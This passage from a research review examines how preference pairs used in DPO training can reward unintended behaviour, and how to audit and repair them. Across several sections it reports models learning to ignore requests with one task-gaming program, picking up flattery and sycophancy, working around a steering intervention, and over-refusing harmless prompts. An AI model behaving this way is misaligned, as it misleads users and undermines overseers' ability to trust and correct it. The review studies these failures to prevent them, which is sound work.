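| Weighted sum, $w = 0.005$ | 13 | 0.82 | 65.8% | 57.1% |
| Log-probability of feasibility plus mass score | 62 | 0.18 | 87.1% | 67.5% |
| Mass score only | 3 | 0.84 | 45.1% | 51.9% |

The feasibility column supports auditing pairs. Before training, about 26% of the model's designs were feasible. Training with the rules that had a gap of 48 points or more raised this to 80–87%, and the rules with smaller gaps raised it less. Counting the feasible designs on each side of the pairs would have predicted most of this pattern.

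The weight $w = 0.005$ shows what can go wrong without that count. On separate validation requirements, it had the highest success rate of 13 weights at picking a design, 23.8% compared with 13.4% for $w = 0.1$. Yet the pairs built with $w = 0.1$ produced a much better model. Cieślak and Łubiński had predicted that the model trained on the $w = 0.005$ pairs would be within four points of the one trained on pairs from the rule that puts feasible designs first, but it was 18.7 points worse.

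The pairs depend on which designs rank last as well as which rank first, whereas picking a winner depends only on the top design. Feasibility had so little weight that the mass score determined most of the ranking. The rejected designs had the wrong mass, but 22% of them were feasible, compared with 35% of the chosen ones, so the model learned relatively little about feasibility from the pairs.

### What average differences leave out

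The engine results suggest a simple test of whether a preference dataset's pairs differ enough on every property that matters. Cieślak and Łubiński divided each rule's feasibility gap and mass gap by the corresponding gaps for the rule that puts feasible designs first, then took the smaller ratio. For the other five rules, ranking the trained models by this number gave almost the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings are identical.

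The correlation is weak evidence because it covers only five rules. Five of the 120 possible orders would give a correlation of 0.90 or more, so a random order would do so about 4% of the time. The researchers describe the result as an ordering check and do not claim it is statistically significant.

They then tried a related criterion on a second task, in which language models design programs that detect heartbeats in ECG recordings within a device's limits on speed and memory. For each weight, they measured the gaps in feasibility and in detection quality and divided each gap by its largest value across all weights. They chose the weight for which the smaller of the two results was highest. Before training, they fixed the criterion and a margin of four points. The pairs had to match those from the rule that puts feasible programs first.

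| Model | Solved, feasible programs first | Solved, weight chosen by the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.7% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 71.5% | 52.3% |

The criterion missed the margin for all three models, but the Llama and Gemma results are hard to interpret. Two of Llama's three training runs on the criterion's pairs produced programs in an invalid format, and Gemma did badly with either set of pairs. Phi gives the clearest result because its training worked well with the other rule and the deficit appeared in every run.

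Phi failed by learning to ignore the user's request. After training on the criterion's pairs, at least 97% of its valid outputs were a single program, which happens to solve 51.2% of the test requirements regardless of the request. This failure was not visible in the two averages, since both gaps were at least 85% as large as those of the more successful rule.

The preference for this program was probably already in the pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński trained a much simpler, linear model on the same two sets of pairs to rank existing programs. It ranked the all-purpose program first for 67% of requirements when trained on the criterion's pairs, and for 25% when trained on the other set. An auditor might have noticed the preference by counting how often each program was chosen and rejected, but the two averages don't show it because they record only whether programs were feasible and accurate.

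Part of the reason lies in the first step of DPO, which follows the average push from all the pairs. Cieślak and Łubiński write the push from pair $i$ as

$$B\,\delta_i + e_i$$

As before, $\delta_i$ is the chosen-minus-rejected difference on the measured properties. $B$ converts that difference into a change in the parameters, and $e_i$ is the effect of everything else in the two responses. Two datasets with the same average $\delta_i$ can still have different first steps because of $e_i$. The researchers didn't measure the size of $e_i$. In the ECG task, it would include the effect of whatever distinguished the all-purpose program from other feasible and accurate programs.

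Averages also lose information about the measured properties themselves. Consider two invented datasets of 100 pairs:

| | Property wins | Property loses | No difference | Mean difference | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 75 | 25 | 0 | +0.5 | 1.10 |
| Dataset B | 50 | 0 | 50 | +0.5 | no finite value |

Both datasets have the same mean difference, so in the linear case the first training step is also the same. But a reward model fitted to dataset A settles on a moderate preference, because a quarter of the pairs go against it. No pairs in dataset B go against the preference, so it keeps growing for as long as training continues. And if the 25 losses in dataset A all come from one type of prompt, a real model can learn an exception for that type. An auditor should therefore report wins and losses separately, by type of prompt, alongside the mean.

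### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can make the chosen response less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to responses that appear in neither column of the outcome table.

An invented example shows how it can happen. A model has three ways to answer a hard question. It can give a confident answer, a hedged answer or an abstention. In the training pairs, the hedged answer always beats the abstention, and no pair contains a confident answer. Suppose that the model represents the three only by how direct they are, with values of 2, 1 and 0. The chosen response is more direct than the rejected one, so DPO increases the weight on directness. If that weight rises by 1, the probabilities change as follows:

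| Response | Directness | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident answer | 2 | 50% | 78% |
| Hedged answer (chosen) | 1 | 30% | 17% |
| Abstention (rejected) | 0 | 20% | 4% |

Training succeeded by the standard of the DPO loss. The hedged answer was 1.5 times as likely as the abstention before training and is about 4 times as likely now. But the model hedges less than before and gives confident answers most of the time, although no pair rewarded them.

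The general rule follows from the fact that probabilities must add up to one. If training changes the score of response $y$ by $\Delta z(y)$, then for a small step its log-probability changes by about

$$\Delta z(y) - \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\,\Delta z(y')$$

A response becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average across all responses. The chosen response's score can rise by less than that if a common alternative has even more of whatever separates chosen from rejected. This happens because real networks share parameters between responses, so an update on one pair also changes the scores of other responses. If the model could adjust each score independently, the update would raise the chosen score, lower the rejected one and leave the rest unchanged, so the chosen response would always become more likely.

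*Decomposing the Delta* cites work by Razin and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues which found that DPO often pushes a model away from rejected responses more than it pulls it towards chosen ones. The paper's own science and engineering scores fit this finding but add little support. Training on the two datasets with incorrect rejected responses gave scores only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than training on the two with correct ones, whatever the chosen response was.

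An auditor can't see displacement in a table of chosen and rejected outcomes, but can look for the conditions that allow it. For each property that separates chosen from rejected responses, the auditor can ask what kind of response would have even more of it, and whether the starting model often writes such responses. In the example, sampling the starting model's answers would have shown that half were confident. After training, the team should count every outcome in the model's answers, including outcomes the pairs never compared.

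### Effects that no single pair shows

Some effects of preference data may be impossible to find by reading pairs one at a time. To stop a model from learning to write questionable fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues used text patterns to remove the relevant pairs from Dolci, but the tendency still grew somewhat during DPO. They then found substantially more of these stories in the examples from the earlier imitation stage. They argue that the model had already learned the behaviour, and that related pairs in Dolci strengthened it without containing it. A simpler possibility is that the text patterns missed some of the pairs.

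Bhalla and colleagues compare this result to subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from training data that has no visible connection to it. Two studies mentioned earlier suggest that preference pairs can also pass on traits this way. In one of them, a tendency to agree with users spread through pairs on neutral subjects. An outcome table for agreement would be empty for such a dataset, because no response in it agrees or disagrees with the user.

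The pairs must still differ in some way for DPO to learn from them, so the signal is in the data even if a reader can't recognize it. The difference may be a slight shift in word choice that is consistent only across thousands of pairs. A classifier that predicts the chosen response from such details could show that a pattern exists, but not which trait the pattern will strengthen. It therefore helps to know which models wrote the responses, and to test the trained model for those models' known tendencies as well as for the properties in the audit.

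The effect of one group of pairs may also depend on the rest of the data. Suppose the chosen response in one dataset is always both more flattering and longer, so either or both properties could explain the labels. Adding a second dataset that rewards short answers and contains no flattery would make length a poorer explanation of the first dataset's labels. The model might then learn a stronger preference for flattery than it would from the first dataset alone. Auditing each dataset separately may therefore not be enough when a team combines several.

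## How can a dataset that rewards the wrong thing be repaired?

If an audit finds a problem, the team can change the pairs, the loss, or the way the model trains on the pairs. Changing the pairs is the easiest repair to check, because the team can recount the outcomes.

### Swapping, dropping or adding pairs

In the invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, abstentions beat correct answers by 400 to 20, although the team wanted the opposite. The team could swap the labels of the 400 bad pairs, drop them, or outvote them with new pairs in which a correct answer beats an abstention. If nothing else changes, outvoting them takes more than 380 new pairs. The last three columns give each outcome's wins minus losses, which set the direction of the first training step in the linear case:

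| Repair | Pairs | Correct beats abstention | Correct | Abstains | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 20 of 420 | −280 | +680 | −400 |
| Add 381 pairs | 1,381 | 401 of 801 | +101 | +299 | −400 |
| Drop 400 pairs | 600 | 20 of 20 | +120 | +280 | −400 |
| Swap 400 pairs | 1,000 | 420 of 420 | +520 | −120 | −400 |

Adding 381 pairs in which a correct answer beats an abstention gives correct answers a majority of one pair over abstentions. The first training step still favours abstentions, because they beat wrong answers in 300 pairs, while correct answers beat wrong answers in only 100. Making that step favour correct answers takes more than 480 new pairs in total. Because the bad pairs are still in the file, raising correct answers' win rate over abstentions to 95% would take 7,580.

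New pairs are much more effective when a cell of the outcome table is empty. The question-answering team in the first example had 100 pairs, none of which compared an abstention with a wrong answer. Adding 31 pairs in which the abstention wins would be enough to rank abstentions above wrong answers after the first step.

Dropping the bad pairs leaves no pair that contradicts the intended ranking, but only 20 pairs still compare correct answers with abstentions. The first training step again favours abstentions. In the linear case, long training would put correct answers first, but a short run might not. Dropping also changes the mix of questions. Of the 400 bad pairs, 380 come from questions that the model can usually answer, so 80% of the remaining pairs come from questions that it usually can't.

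Swapping gives the intended ranking from the first step, provided the outcome labels are right. If one in ten of the 400 answers labeled correct is wrong, swapping creates 40 pairs that reward a wrong answer over an abstention. Dropping the pairs instead would lose only 40 good examples. The team should therefore read a sample of the pairs by hand before swapping them.

### When a program decides which labels are wrong

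Most teams don't have a reference answer for every prompt, so they use automatic methods to find suspicious pairs. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 such methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Ten of them use one of five ways to flag pairs, then either remove the flagged pairs or swap their labels. The flags come from an LLM judge, reward models trained on the dataset itself, a majority or unanimous vote of six public reward models, or a measure of how much the prompt helps a model predict each response. The other three only remove pairs.

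For each cleaned dataset, the researchers trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the chosen responses and then applied DPO. A reward model that had played no part in the cleaning scored the trained model's answers. Removing the pairs flagged by a majority vote was the only method that raised the average score on all four datasets:

| Pairs flagged by majority vote | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
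|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swapped | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Across all five ways of flagging pairs, removing the flagged pairs raised the score in 13 of 20 comparisons, while swapping their labels raised it in only three. Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged HelpSteer2 pairs to find out why. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Neither response to such a prompt is much good, so swapping the labels can't help. Some of the flagged labels were right, and swapping made them wrong. The swap of 1,000 LMArena labels described earlier had a better chance of working because the researchers had identified a specific fault that those pairs shared.

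Removal by majority vote also worked with most other training methods. Yeh and Li tried eight preference-training algorithms, including DPO, on the four datasets, and the average score rose in 30 of the 32 combinations. The worse of the two exceptions was CPO on HelpSteer2, where the score fell from 6.92 to 4.31. With DPO on four other base models, removal helped in 11 of 16 cases. All five failures were on UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2.

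The right amount of data to remove is hard to predict. When the researchers removed the pairs with the smallest reward gaps, the best of four cutoffs was 30% for HH-RLHF, 10% for UltraFeedback, 20% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% for HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, even the best cutoff gave a lower score than no cleaning.

These results are less informative about label errors than they seem. One filter ignores the labels and keeps the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, yet it raised the score on three of the four datasets. The benchmark also reports how often GPT-4o rated answers from the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the original model's. Ties count as successes, so a rate above 50% doesn't establish an improvement. Swapping labels by majority vote reached 55% on PKU-SafeRLHF even though it lowered the average score by more than three points.

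Reward models may also share biases, in which case a committee of them will clean the data in a way that another reward model scores highly. A committee that scored any answer above an abstention would remove the invented dataset's 400 bad pairs, but also the 300 that teach the model to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer.

### Correcting the loss for length

Sometimes a team knows that its labels favour a property too much but can't say which individual labels are wrong. It can then keep every pair and change the loss. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed length-regularized DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues describe as adding a length term to the DPO margin. If $u$ is the margin and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, the loss for one pair becomes

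$$-\log \sigma\big(u + \alpha(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)$$

Despite its plus sign, the added term discourages length. When the chosen response is longer, the term accounts for part of its win, which leaves less for the model to learn. With $\alpha = 0.005$, a pair's starting weight falls from 0.50 to 0.38 if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer and rises to 0.62 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

The developer has to choose $\alpha$, and a bad choice can damage the model. Ferrara and colleagues found that the published value of 0.02 cut the average answer on their data to 138 tokens, less than half the length before DPO, so they used 0.005 in their main comparison.

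### Learning the size of the bias

BA-DPO, the method that Ferrara and colleagues propose, estimates the correction during training and works for any property that a program can detect:

1. The team declares a property. For each pair, a program sets $\Delta$ to +1 if only the chosen response has it, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 otherwise.
2. The method assumes that annotator $k$ adds a bias $\theta_k$ to the reward of any response with the property. The bias doesn't affect the normalizing term $Z(x)$, so the derivation of DPO still works, and the loss becomes $-\log \sigma(u + \theta_k \Delta)$.
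3. Training adjusts the language model and the biases together, starting with every bias at zero.
4. The team discards the biases and keeps the language model.

The method can use one bias for all annotators if the dataset doesn't identify them, or learn a shared average and a deviation for each person if it does. The shared average matters most for the trained model. When the researchers gave each annotator a separate bias with no shared average, the correction removed only 17% of the added length, because each bias was updated only on its own annotator's votes.

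The test of the method used 30,847 human judgments from MultiPref, made by 227 annotators. In 58.7% of these judgments, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won 73% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.99. If the method learned a bias of 0.99, a win for the longer response would start with a weight of 0.27 and a win for the shorter one with 0.73. Since 73% × 0.27 equals 27% × 0.73, the two kinds of pair would cancel out, and training would initially favor neither longer nor shorter responses. The learned bias was lower, about 0.7 to 0.8, so the method treated some of the longer responses' wins as deserved.

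The next table gives the average answer length after training. The gap is the model's accuracy at predicting held-out votes on pairs of clearly different length, minus its accuracy on the other pairs, in percentage points. A large positive gap suggests that the model has learned to favour length.

| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B: tokens | Gap | Llama 3.1 8B: tokens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 289 | – | 310 | – |
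| DPO | 385 | +12.6 | 378 | +9.5 |
| Length-regularized DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| BA-DPO, one bias for everyone | 341 | +1.9 | 344 | +3.4 |
| BA-DPO, shared average and deviations | 335 | +0.1 | 347 | +4.6 |

Plain DPO added 96 tokens to the smaller model's answers, and BA-DPO removed about half of that increase. Length-regularized DPO removed more, but its negative gap suggests it had started to favour short answers. BA-DPO moved the models no further from their starting point than DPO did. A reward model rated the smaller model's answers about the same after either method, but the 8B model's average score fell from 6.5 to 6.1. The reward model tends to give longer answers higher scores, so the drop may not mean the answers got worse.

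BA-DPO may also have a more serious drawback. In a separate set of runs with the smaller model, it lowered accuracy on pairs of clearly different length from 64% to 53%, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed at about 52%. Once the correction had removed the preference for length, the model predicted the votes barely better than chance. Perhaps length had decided most of the votes, or perhaps the correction also removed some of the model's preference for the real quality that came with longer answers. The votes alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

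Some imbalances may not need a correction. In MultiPref, responses with Markdown formatting won about as consistently as longer responses, with log-odds of 0.98, but only 26.4% of judgments compared a formatted response with an unformatted one. DPO raised the smaller model's use of Markdown by 3.5 percentage points, which is within the variation between training runs.

### When the reward moves to another property

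Correcting for one property can strengthen another. When the stronger length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, 70% of them contained Markdown after adjusting for length, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to formatting.

The researchers studied the problem more directly by adding signatures to UltraFeedback's responses and simulating 60 annotators, who on average favoured names associated with women and with Black people. Before DPO, the smaller model gave each kind of name a probability of about 50%. DPO raised this to 96% for women's names and 99% for names associated with Black people. When the researchers declared both gender and race, BA-DPO with one bias per property lowered these to 55% and 61%. When they declared only gender, the probability fell only to 84% for women's names and stayed at 99% for names associated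 with Black people. The model had learned to prefer names with both associations, so correcting for one had little effect.

The researchers also repaired a model after DPO had made it biased. They took the model's answers, made copies that differed only in the signature, and trained it on every pair in both orders with a fixed offset in the loss. After this calibration, the probabilities returned to about 50% and 47%. The repair required no new votes, but someone had to decide that 50% was the right target. Length has no equally obvious target, since some questions need long answers.

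### Changing what the model learns from the pairs

Properties such as flattery or overconfidence are harder to define in a few lines of code. Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to keep a model from learning such properties:

- Data filtering removes examples, or individual words, in which a detector finds the property.
- Reward shaping subtracts the detector's score $s(x,y)$ from the reward, so that $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$. The developer sets the strength $\lambda$.
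- Activation steering adds a vector for the property to the model's internal vectors during training. The model then already shows the property and has less reason to learn it. The developer removes the vector afterwards.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the property in the training prompt, so that the model can attribute it to the instruction. The prompt is absent when people use the model.

The researchers first tried to undo formatting habits that Llama 3.1 8B picks up from Dolci, targeting bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal lines and tables one at a time. They measured recovery on a scale where 0% is the habit's rate after ordinary DPO and 100% is its rate before. Reward shaping and filtering out individual tokens most consistently came close to full recovery, and generally did little harm to benchmark accuracy. Results varied considerably with the detector, and some combinations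 overshot 100%.

Targeting one habit usually reduced the others too. A simple detector trained to find bold text, for example, may respond to decorative formatting in general. Detectors based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but recovered less of the original behaviour. A team that wants fewer emoji but still needs tables should therefore measure both after training.

The best method depends on the property. Token filtering worked less well on planted traits that spread through a whole response, such as cheerfulness, because deleting a few words doesn't remove them. For refusals, inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement, so the researchers left it out of that comparison. On models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping most reliably increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Reward shaping can also strengthen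 a behaviour beyond what the pairs reward, which filtering can't do because it only removes a signal.

Steering could even backfire. When Bhalla and colleagues steered the model toward refusal on the chosen responses, training weakened the effect of the refusal vector. They suggest the model had learned to work around the intervention, since the pairs were teaching it to comply. Steering on the rejected responses worked better because it accounted for the refusals the dataset penalized.

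Narrow behaviours were the hardest to repair. The researchers tried to reduce the four habits that their search of Dolci had predicted, including flattery on physics questions and invented links. Even with the best method for each habit, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable improvement. Stronger reward shaping lowered general sycophancy only to about its level before DPO, which was already high. Very strong shaping reduced benchmark accuracy.

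### Auditing the repaired dataset

A repair can fix the cell that failed the audit and leave a problem elsewhere, so the team should repeat the whole audit. In the invented dataset, the new count should cover every pair with exactly one abstention. The last column assumes that abstentions are always shorter than answers:

| Version | Abstentions win, usually answerable | Abstentions win, usually not answerable | Longer response wins |
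|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 410 of 420 (98%) | 290 of 300 (97%) | 3% |
| Bad pairs dropped | 30 of 40 (75%) | 270 of 280 (96%) | 6% |
| Bad pairs swapped | 30 of 420 (7%) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 58% |

After dropping, abstentions still win most of their comparisons on questions that the model can usually answer. All 30 of these wins are against wrong answers, so the labels are correct, but a model could still learn to abstain on every question. The remaining pairs also strongly favour brevity. Swapping does much better on both counts, but it leaves a small preference for longer responses. At 58%, this is slightly larger than the imbalance in WebGPT, where the reward model came to rely heavily on length. The team could add pairs in which a detailed abstention beats a short wrong answer, then count again.

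The second audit needs new evidence. If an LLM judge picked the pairs to swap, the same judge will probably approve of the result, so someone should read a new random sample by hand. A correction to the loss doesn't change the pairs, so counting them again won't show whether it worked. In MultiPref, for example, the longer response still wins 73% of the time after BA-DPO. The team has to examine the trained model's answers instead, including formatting and other properties the correction didn't target.

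## How often does an audit change the conclusion?

Audits have changed conclusions about several well-known datasets, but these cases don't show how often that happens. The answer also depends on what counts as a conclusion, because a change can occur at four levels:

- The label of a pair changes if the rejected response turns out to be the better one.
- The description of a dataset changes if its pairs turn out to reward something the designers didn't intend.
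- The behaviour of a model changes if a team repairs the pairs and trains again.
- A published claim or ranking changes if the corrected data no longer supports it.

A change at one level may not lead to a change at the next. If an audit reverses 100 labels in favour of longer responses and 100 in favour of shorter ones, the dataset rewards length as much as before, so its description stays the same. A new description may make little difference to a model that already behaves as the designers want, and a model can improve without overtaking any other on a leaderboard.

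### The known cases side by side

| Level | What the researchers did | Out of | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Argilla rated the Intel Orca pairs again | 12,859 pairs | 16% reversed, 31% tied |
| Label | Argilla replaced UltraFeedback's overall scores with averaged ratings | About 60,000 prompts | New chosen response for about half |
| Label | Lyu and Rahmani had a model read each prompt only once | 465 pairs | 14% reversed |
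| Label | Djuhera and colleagues compared labels with a reward model | Five datasets | 20–30% disputed in four of them |
| Description | Movva and colleagues searched LMArena's votes | The 16% of pairs with the refusal feature | Refusing lowers the win rate by 31 points |
| Description | Oprea and Bâra checked HH-RLHF for length bias | Responses of about 950 characters | Chosen responses 16 characters longer |
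| Description | *Preferred, Not Safer* compared clinicians' votes with their safety ratings | 5,168 pairs | Chosen answer rated more harmful in 4% |
| Behaviour | Movva and colleagues flipped 1,000 LMArena labels | Safety questions in RewardBench 2 | Accuracy up from 8.9% to 46.2% |
| Behaviour | Lyu and Rahmani trained on the new labels | 1,319 harmless prompts | Refusals down 3.0 points |
| Behaviour | Argilla trained Notus on its new UltraFeedback pairs | 805 AlpacaEval prompts | Win rate up 0.8 points |
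| Behaviour | Djuhera and colleagues removed disputed pairs | Ten comparisons | Average score up 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| Behaviour | *Decomposing the Delta* preferred wrong answers to correct ones | Science and engineering questions | Score 0.6 points lower than with the correct order |
| Behaviour | Cieślak and Łubiński changed the rule that ranks designs | 4,000 pairs per rule | 59.6% solved instead of 75.8% |
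| Ranking | Movva and colleagues recalculated LMArena's scores with flipped labels | 30 models | 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points |

These figures have different denominators, so averaging them would be meaningless. They show that the number of changed labels is a poor guide to the effect on a model. Argilla made many changes to UltraFeedback, but these moved the model's benchmark score far less than Movva and colleagues moved safety accuracy by flipping 1,000 labels.

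Much of this contrast probably comes from whether the label changes pushed the model in a consistent direction. The 1,000 flipped labels all concerned refusals, whereas many of Argilla's changes may have replaced one good response with another. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* explains formally why this matters. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common on the chosen side than on the rejected side, so label changes that don't alter this balance have little effect on what the model learns. The disputed pairs that Djuhera and colleagues removed were also spread out, with a noticeable share in most task categories.

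### Where a change stops and where it continues

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how label errors affect a reward model's choices. Wu swapped the labels on randomly chosen pairs in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters. With 10% of the labels swapped, the reward model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs, but accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, a drop few teams would notice. The average score gap between chosen and rejected responses halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

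Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared when half were swapped. The faulty reward models' own scores still rose with the number of candidates, so a team relying on them would have thought the responses were steadily improving. A reward model trained on the original labels judged the results, so the test measures the responses' agreement with those labels rather than their quality.

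The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping 30% of the labels nearly destroyed the signal when the errors were in the closest calls, but left most of it intact when they were in the clearest cases. Asking annotators to confirm their choices may not catch such errors. In an experiment with 50 people, Wu sometimes showed participants the response they had rejected and told them they had picked it. They failed to notice in 91% of 200 trials, and many justified the choice.

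Changing how often each pair of responses is compared can also change a model's behaviour, even if no label changes. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable parameter, and raising it makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. The dataset has 50 comparisons of the first response with the third, but only five of each other pair. DPO therefore raises the parameter, and the best response ends up last. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO increases the average reward instead.

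Sometimes counting the claims in the preference pairs does predict how the trained model will behave. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) trains models to write summaries that stick to the evidence. In one test, the researchers left out the steps that matched the summaries and checked their usefulness. The resulting pairs had the widest gap in scores from the automatic fact-checker, but the chosen summaries contained fewer claims than the rejected ones, a warning sign that a count before training would have revealed. The trained model repeated itself more and made fewer supported claims.

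The choice of pairs can even decide whether DPO seems to help. *BITS Pilani at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) describes a system for detecting polarizing text. Its F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.780 before DPO. Training on 330 pairs, filtered for duplicates and unequal lengths, raised the score to 0.789, but training on all 721 candidate pairs lowered it to 0.764. The larger set cut missed cases from 158 to 64 but raised false alarms from 137 to 274.

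### Removing inconsistent annotators

An audit can also question the people who supply the labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harm of prompts from 0 to 100. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict, harmful or not, for 18.6% of prompts. The filter worked as follows:

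1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. The researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed.
2. For every theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's ratings.
3. They divided this by the variance they would expect from the same number of prompts drawn at random from the person's ratings. A ratio well below 1 means that the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.
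4. They split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew five raters per prompt from the whole group, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. They then compared the majority verdicts, using a rating of 50 as the cutoff.

This ratio can be high even for an annotator who would give the same answer twice, because a theme can include both mild and serious prompts, and a careful annotator will rate them differently. The filter may therefore remove some of the most attentive people. The half labeled less consistent gave lower harm ratings, which could reflect either carelessness or a willingness to rate mild prompts as mild.

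The 18.6% is also hard to reconstruct. The detailed results list 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators voted, and 11 when only the less consistent half did, but not the total number of prompts. If the percentage refers to the 17, there were about 91 prompts. If it combines both groups, there were about 150, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed only about 11% of verdicts. Using a random half of the annotators would probably change some close verdicts too, but the comparison doesn't include that test.

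The paper's other headline figure, a 13.2-point difference between the two halves' average harm ratings, needs a similar adjustment. Removing one of two equal halves moves the overall average by only half that, or about 6.6 points.

The researchers' evidence from repeated questions is more direct. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical response again and changed the score by at least 15 points. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. If a developer turns such ratings into pairs, the label can depend on when the person answered. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of the items, which would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget.

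The harm ratings apply to single prompts, not preference pairs, so the 18.6% isn't a rate of reversed preference labels. The ratings also don't show whether the filter would improve a reward model.

### How far did the leaderboards move?

AlpacaEval's LLM judge tends to favour long answers. To correct for this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression to the judge's verdicts:

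$$P(m \succ b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ and $\theta_b$ are the strengths of the tested model and the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in answer length, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term accounts for the prompt's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

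The paper lists new ranks for 20 of more than 120 models, the top 15 after the correction and the bottom five. Their ranks changed by a median of six places. A GPT-4 version from June 2023 rose 20 places, while three open models tuned on preference data each fell eight. The win rate of one of the three, a DPO-trained model from Snorkel, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Most of the listed models ranked high after the correction, so the list probably overrepresents models that rose.

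Ranks can also exaggerate small changes. Guanaco-13B fell 12 places when its win rate dropped by half a point, because many weak models had similar scores.

The corrected ranking matches Chatbot Arena's more closely, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94 (p = 0.07). But human voters on that site also respond to style, so the closer match doesn't prove that the new order reflects quality. The correction also doesn't fully remove the effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate still ranged from 23% to 29%, depending on how long the researchers told it to make its answers.

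Chatbot Arena later made a similar change. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the site's developers added four features to the Bradley–Terry model that produces the ranking: answer length, headers, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest coefficient. Of the 20 models in the published comparison, 15 changed rank, with a median move of 2.5 places:

- Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th.
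- GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th.
- Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.
- The latest ChatGPT-4o model stayed first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from second to a tie for first on hard prompts.

LMSYS acknowledges that length may correlate with real quality. The site, now called Arena, also checks answers for factual errors. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, including these checks raises some models' scores and lowers others'.

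Other corrections have barely affected the rankings. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in January 2026 the site began applying its filters for poor-quality votes more consistently, which led to "minimal adjustments" in the rankings. In May, the site corrected two new biases in votes from converted chat sessions. One favoured the model on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

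A ranking can be fragile even if most corrections don't change it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes that most affected the order and recalculated the scores without them. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed Chatbot Arena's top model. MT-Bench was notably more robust. Because the researchers deliberately chose the most influential votes, the result shows how close the leading models were but doesn't measure how often an ordinary audit would change the top model.

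### Has anyone reversed a published result?

Inspecting their own preference pairs seems never to have led researchers to withdraw or reverse a published finding about DPO or RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Such a correction could be easy to miss because teams may report it in a dataset note or a model card, which is how the UltraFeedback error became public. Correcting that error didn't overturn the main result for Zephyr, because Notus, trained on the corrected pairs, performed about as well.

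In the closest cases, such as the studies by Lyu and Rahmani and by the BITS Pilani team, the original paper reported both versions, so nobody had to retract anything.

Correcting a dataset may also leave published claims unchanged because of how researchers test them. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences, which many papers use as evidence for new training methods, don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. If a correction makes a model's answers more accurate but less polished, an LLM judge could give them the same score or even a lower one.

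### Why the known cases can't supply a base rate

None of these studies gives the share of all preference datasets, or of all papers that train on them, for which an audit would change the conclusion. Counting the published cases wouldn't give it either, because researchers tend to examine suspicious datasets first and seldom publish audits that find nothing.

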